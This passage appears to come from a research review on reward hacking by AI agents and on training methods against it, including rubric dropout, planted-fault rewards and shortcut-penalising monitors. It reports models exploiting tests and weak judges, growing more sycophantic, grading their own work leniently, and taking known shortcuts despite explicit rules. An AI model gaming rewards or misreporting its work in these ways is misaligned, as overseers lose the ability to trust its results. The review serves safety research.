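Several studies found that models which learn to game one reward also cheat elsewhere. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on a toy task also cheated on two sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to exploit coding tests, and the model's rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training a model to be sycophantic raised its rate of exploiting coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

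Other evidence suggests that the spread is limited. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking in code showed no misaligned behaviour on the paper's main test. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active, which they consider a possible early warning.

Training a model to be honest in one setting can also make it more honest in others. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit simple mistakes and found that they also became more willing to admit hidden objectives when questioned. But those objectives came from the models' instructions. An objective learned in training might be harder to uncover, partly because the model may be unable to describe it. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI has trained models to write a confession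 after each answer, rewarding honesty regardless of how good the answer was. Those confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

Gaming a reward may spread to other behavior more easily than honesty does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) identified a direction in a model's internal activity linked to reward hacking. Pushing the activity in that direction while the model wrote short stories made the characters lie more, while pushing it the other way had a smaller effect, making them more honest.

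None of these studies measured whether a model checks its experiments. Training agents to confess would make their reports more honest, but the agents might still leave known flaws in their work, as agents did in most of the 800 research runs described earlier.

### Hidden and changing rubrics

Hiding the rubric from the agent, as Faraday's developers did, probably helps within a single attempt, but the agent can still learn the criteria from the rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't show their models the rubrics in training either, and the models still learned to exploit the weak judge. They didn't train any models with visible rubrics for comparison, so hiding the rubrics may at least slow this learning.

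A rubric that keeps changing is harder to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. All attempts at the same question face the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them is still fair. On average, a better answer keeps its advantage. What changes is how much the advantage varies from step to step, which is given by

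variance = f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²,

where f is the share of criteria left out, w is the weight of a criterion and δ is how far the answer is ahead of the others on it.

Suppose one answer leads on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. With half of the criteria left out, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from the narrow trick than from the broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method might work and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

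Researchers trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and regularly scored the answers with a stronger judge. For the largest model, leaving out half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Peak scores were much closer, at 67.5% and 69.8% for science and 31.2% and 31.5% for medicine. Leaving out criteria slowed the decline on science but didn't stop it. The stronger judge's score still fell by 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were used.

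A developer who stopped training at the right moment would get most of the benefit without dropout. That moment is hard to notice because the training judge's score keeps rising. The stronger judge could reveal it, but costs 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure and the panel's score peaked within 100 training steps of each other.

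In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers did worse still, perhaps because the model was learning to game those criteria. Dropout works less well when criteria are near-copies of each other. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together.

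The method also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. If a research rubric has no criterion for whether a check could have failed, leaving out half of its other criteria won't train the agent to run checks that can fail.

### Rewards for what the agent does next

A rubric can tie credit to evidence. Fan and Yoon have the judge score each criterion on whether the response meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion gets the lowest of the three scores. A leakage test that the agent ran at the wrong stage might get 1 for content and 0.1 for meeting the requirement, so it would earn 0.1. With an average, the high score could offset the low one, as it can in Faraday's rubric.

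Their full method raised accuracy on a medical test by 6 to 20 points compared with training with an ordinary judge. But it also rewrites the rubric during training and adds a separate reward for including the right facts, so the lowest-score rule may account for only part of the gain.

Another option is to reward what an agent does after a check rather than what it writes about the check. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) studied agents that search for information and note which answers they still consider possible. An outcome reward gives a lucky guess full credit, even if the agent's notes list several candidates. The researchers instead used a reward that teaches the agent to keep working when several candidates remain. The trained agent waited for sufficient evidence far more often than the original model. Adding a reward for the notes themselves didn't improve accuracy.

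Developers could reward a research agent for repairing the experiment or weakening the claim after a failed check. But an agent could exploit this reward by introducing a small bug, finding it and fixing it. If the reward covers only failed checks, the agent also isn't penalized for choosing checks that always pass. Planting faults avoids both problems because the developer knows which faults were there before the agent started.

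The reward for finding a planted fault has to be large enough to make searching worthwhile. If an agent finds 20% of the faults and can earn 1 for reporting that an experiment is clean, the reward for finding a fault must exceed 5. A reward far larger than necessary causes false alarms. When searching for bugs earned three times as much on average as bluffing, both of the models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained on code ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. When searching earned twice as much, they judged correct programs about as well as before training.

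Developers can reward "no fault found" only in experiments they know to be clean, but they can't be sure that any realistic experiment is clean. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward and lowering it once the model is better at finding faults. In three runs on hard logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest with a reward that otherwise led to at most 47% honesty.

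Combining an outcome reward with a penalty for bad process has produced large improvements in programming. *The Verification Horizon* added a monitor that reads the agent's trajectory and penalises shortcuts such as looking up the official fix online. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents solved without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, while the share solved with a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The total share solved fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have thought the monitor made the agent worse.

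The same monitor produced these figures, so they exclude any shortcuts it missed. The Qwen Team also had to keep updating its list of shortcuts because the agent found new ones. The monitor penalises cheating, which is easier to define than careless checking.

Training an agent that grades itself requires even more caution. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes training in which the same model writes answers and judges them. Without extra safeguards, the model can learn to mark almost every criterion as met, because lenient grading raises its reward just as better answers do.

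### An experiment that could settle the question

The planted-fault tests described earlier could also show what different rewards teach an agent. Researchers could train three copies of one model on the same research tasks and reward all three for their results. The first would receive no other reward, the second would also receive one for each check the judge sees, and the third would also receive one for handling planted faults correctly. The training faults might include duplicated test data and frozen layers. The researchers would then test all three copies under conditions that none had met in training.

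| Test condition | What a careful agent would do | What a box-ticking agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of fault, such as a feature that stands in for the label | Choose different checks and find many of the faults | Repeat the checks from training and miss most of them |
| No grader, and the agent knows it | Find about as many faults as before | Check much less |
| Checks that use up a limited budget | Drop the checks for unlikely faults first | Keep the checks that used to earn credit |
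| Honest corrections that lower the visible score | Correct the experiment and report the lower score | Mention the problem and keep the higher score |

The researchers would need to measure separately how often an agent starts a check, how often the check gives the right verdict, and how often the agent then corrects the error. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) distinguishes these three rates. An agent that runs checks only as a formality could score very well on the first without doing well on the other two. As in any test with planted faults, some of the experiments should have no faults.

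Distinguishing a detection rate of 70% from one of 50% with 80% power takes a little over 90 experiments per group. Each reward would also need several training runs with different seeds. With three runs per reward and four test conditions, that makes about 3,300 experiments. If each took an hour on a seventh of a graphics processor, as Faraday's did, testing would need about 480 processor-hours, plus the computation for training and running the models. A well-funded laboratory could afford this.

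Nobody appears to have published the full experiment. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested seven agents on data tasks with a planted shortcut, where honesty lowers the visible score. In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as one device, and each source shifts the correct answer by its own fixed amount. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can look up the shift instead of predicting the answer. This fails on the hidden data, which comes from new sources.

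Agents exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Six of the seven agents showed in most of their shortcut runs that they had recognised the problem, for example by naming the shortcut. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not lower the rate. They took shortcuts in 35 of 63 runs without this step and 40 of 71 with it.

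Some of these cases are debatable. Agents without the explicit rule were told to get the best public score, and looking up a device's usual shift is a reasonable way to do that. The results under the rule are better evidence, because those agents were clearly warned and still used the shortcut more than half the time.

Prasad and colleagues changed the agents' instructions, not their training, so their results can't show what rewarding checks would do. But the study's tasks already include hidden data that reveal whether an improvement is real. A simple first experiment would be to use these tasks to compare agents trained with and without a reward for checks.
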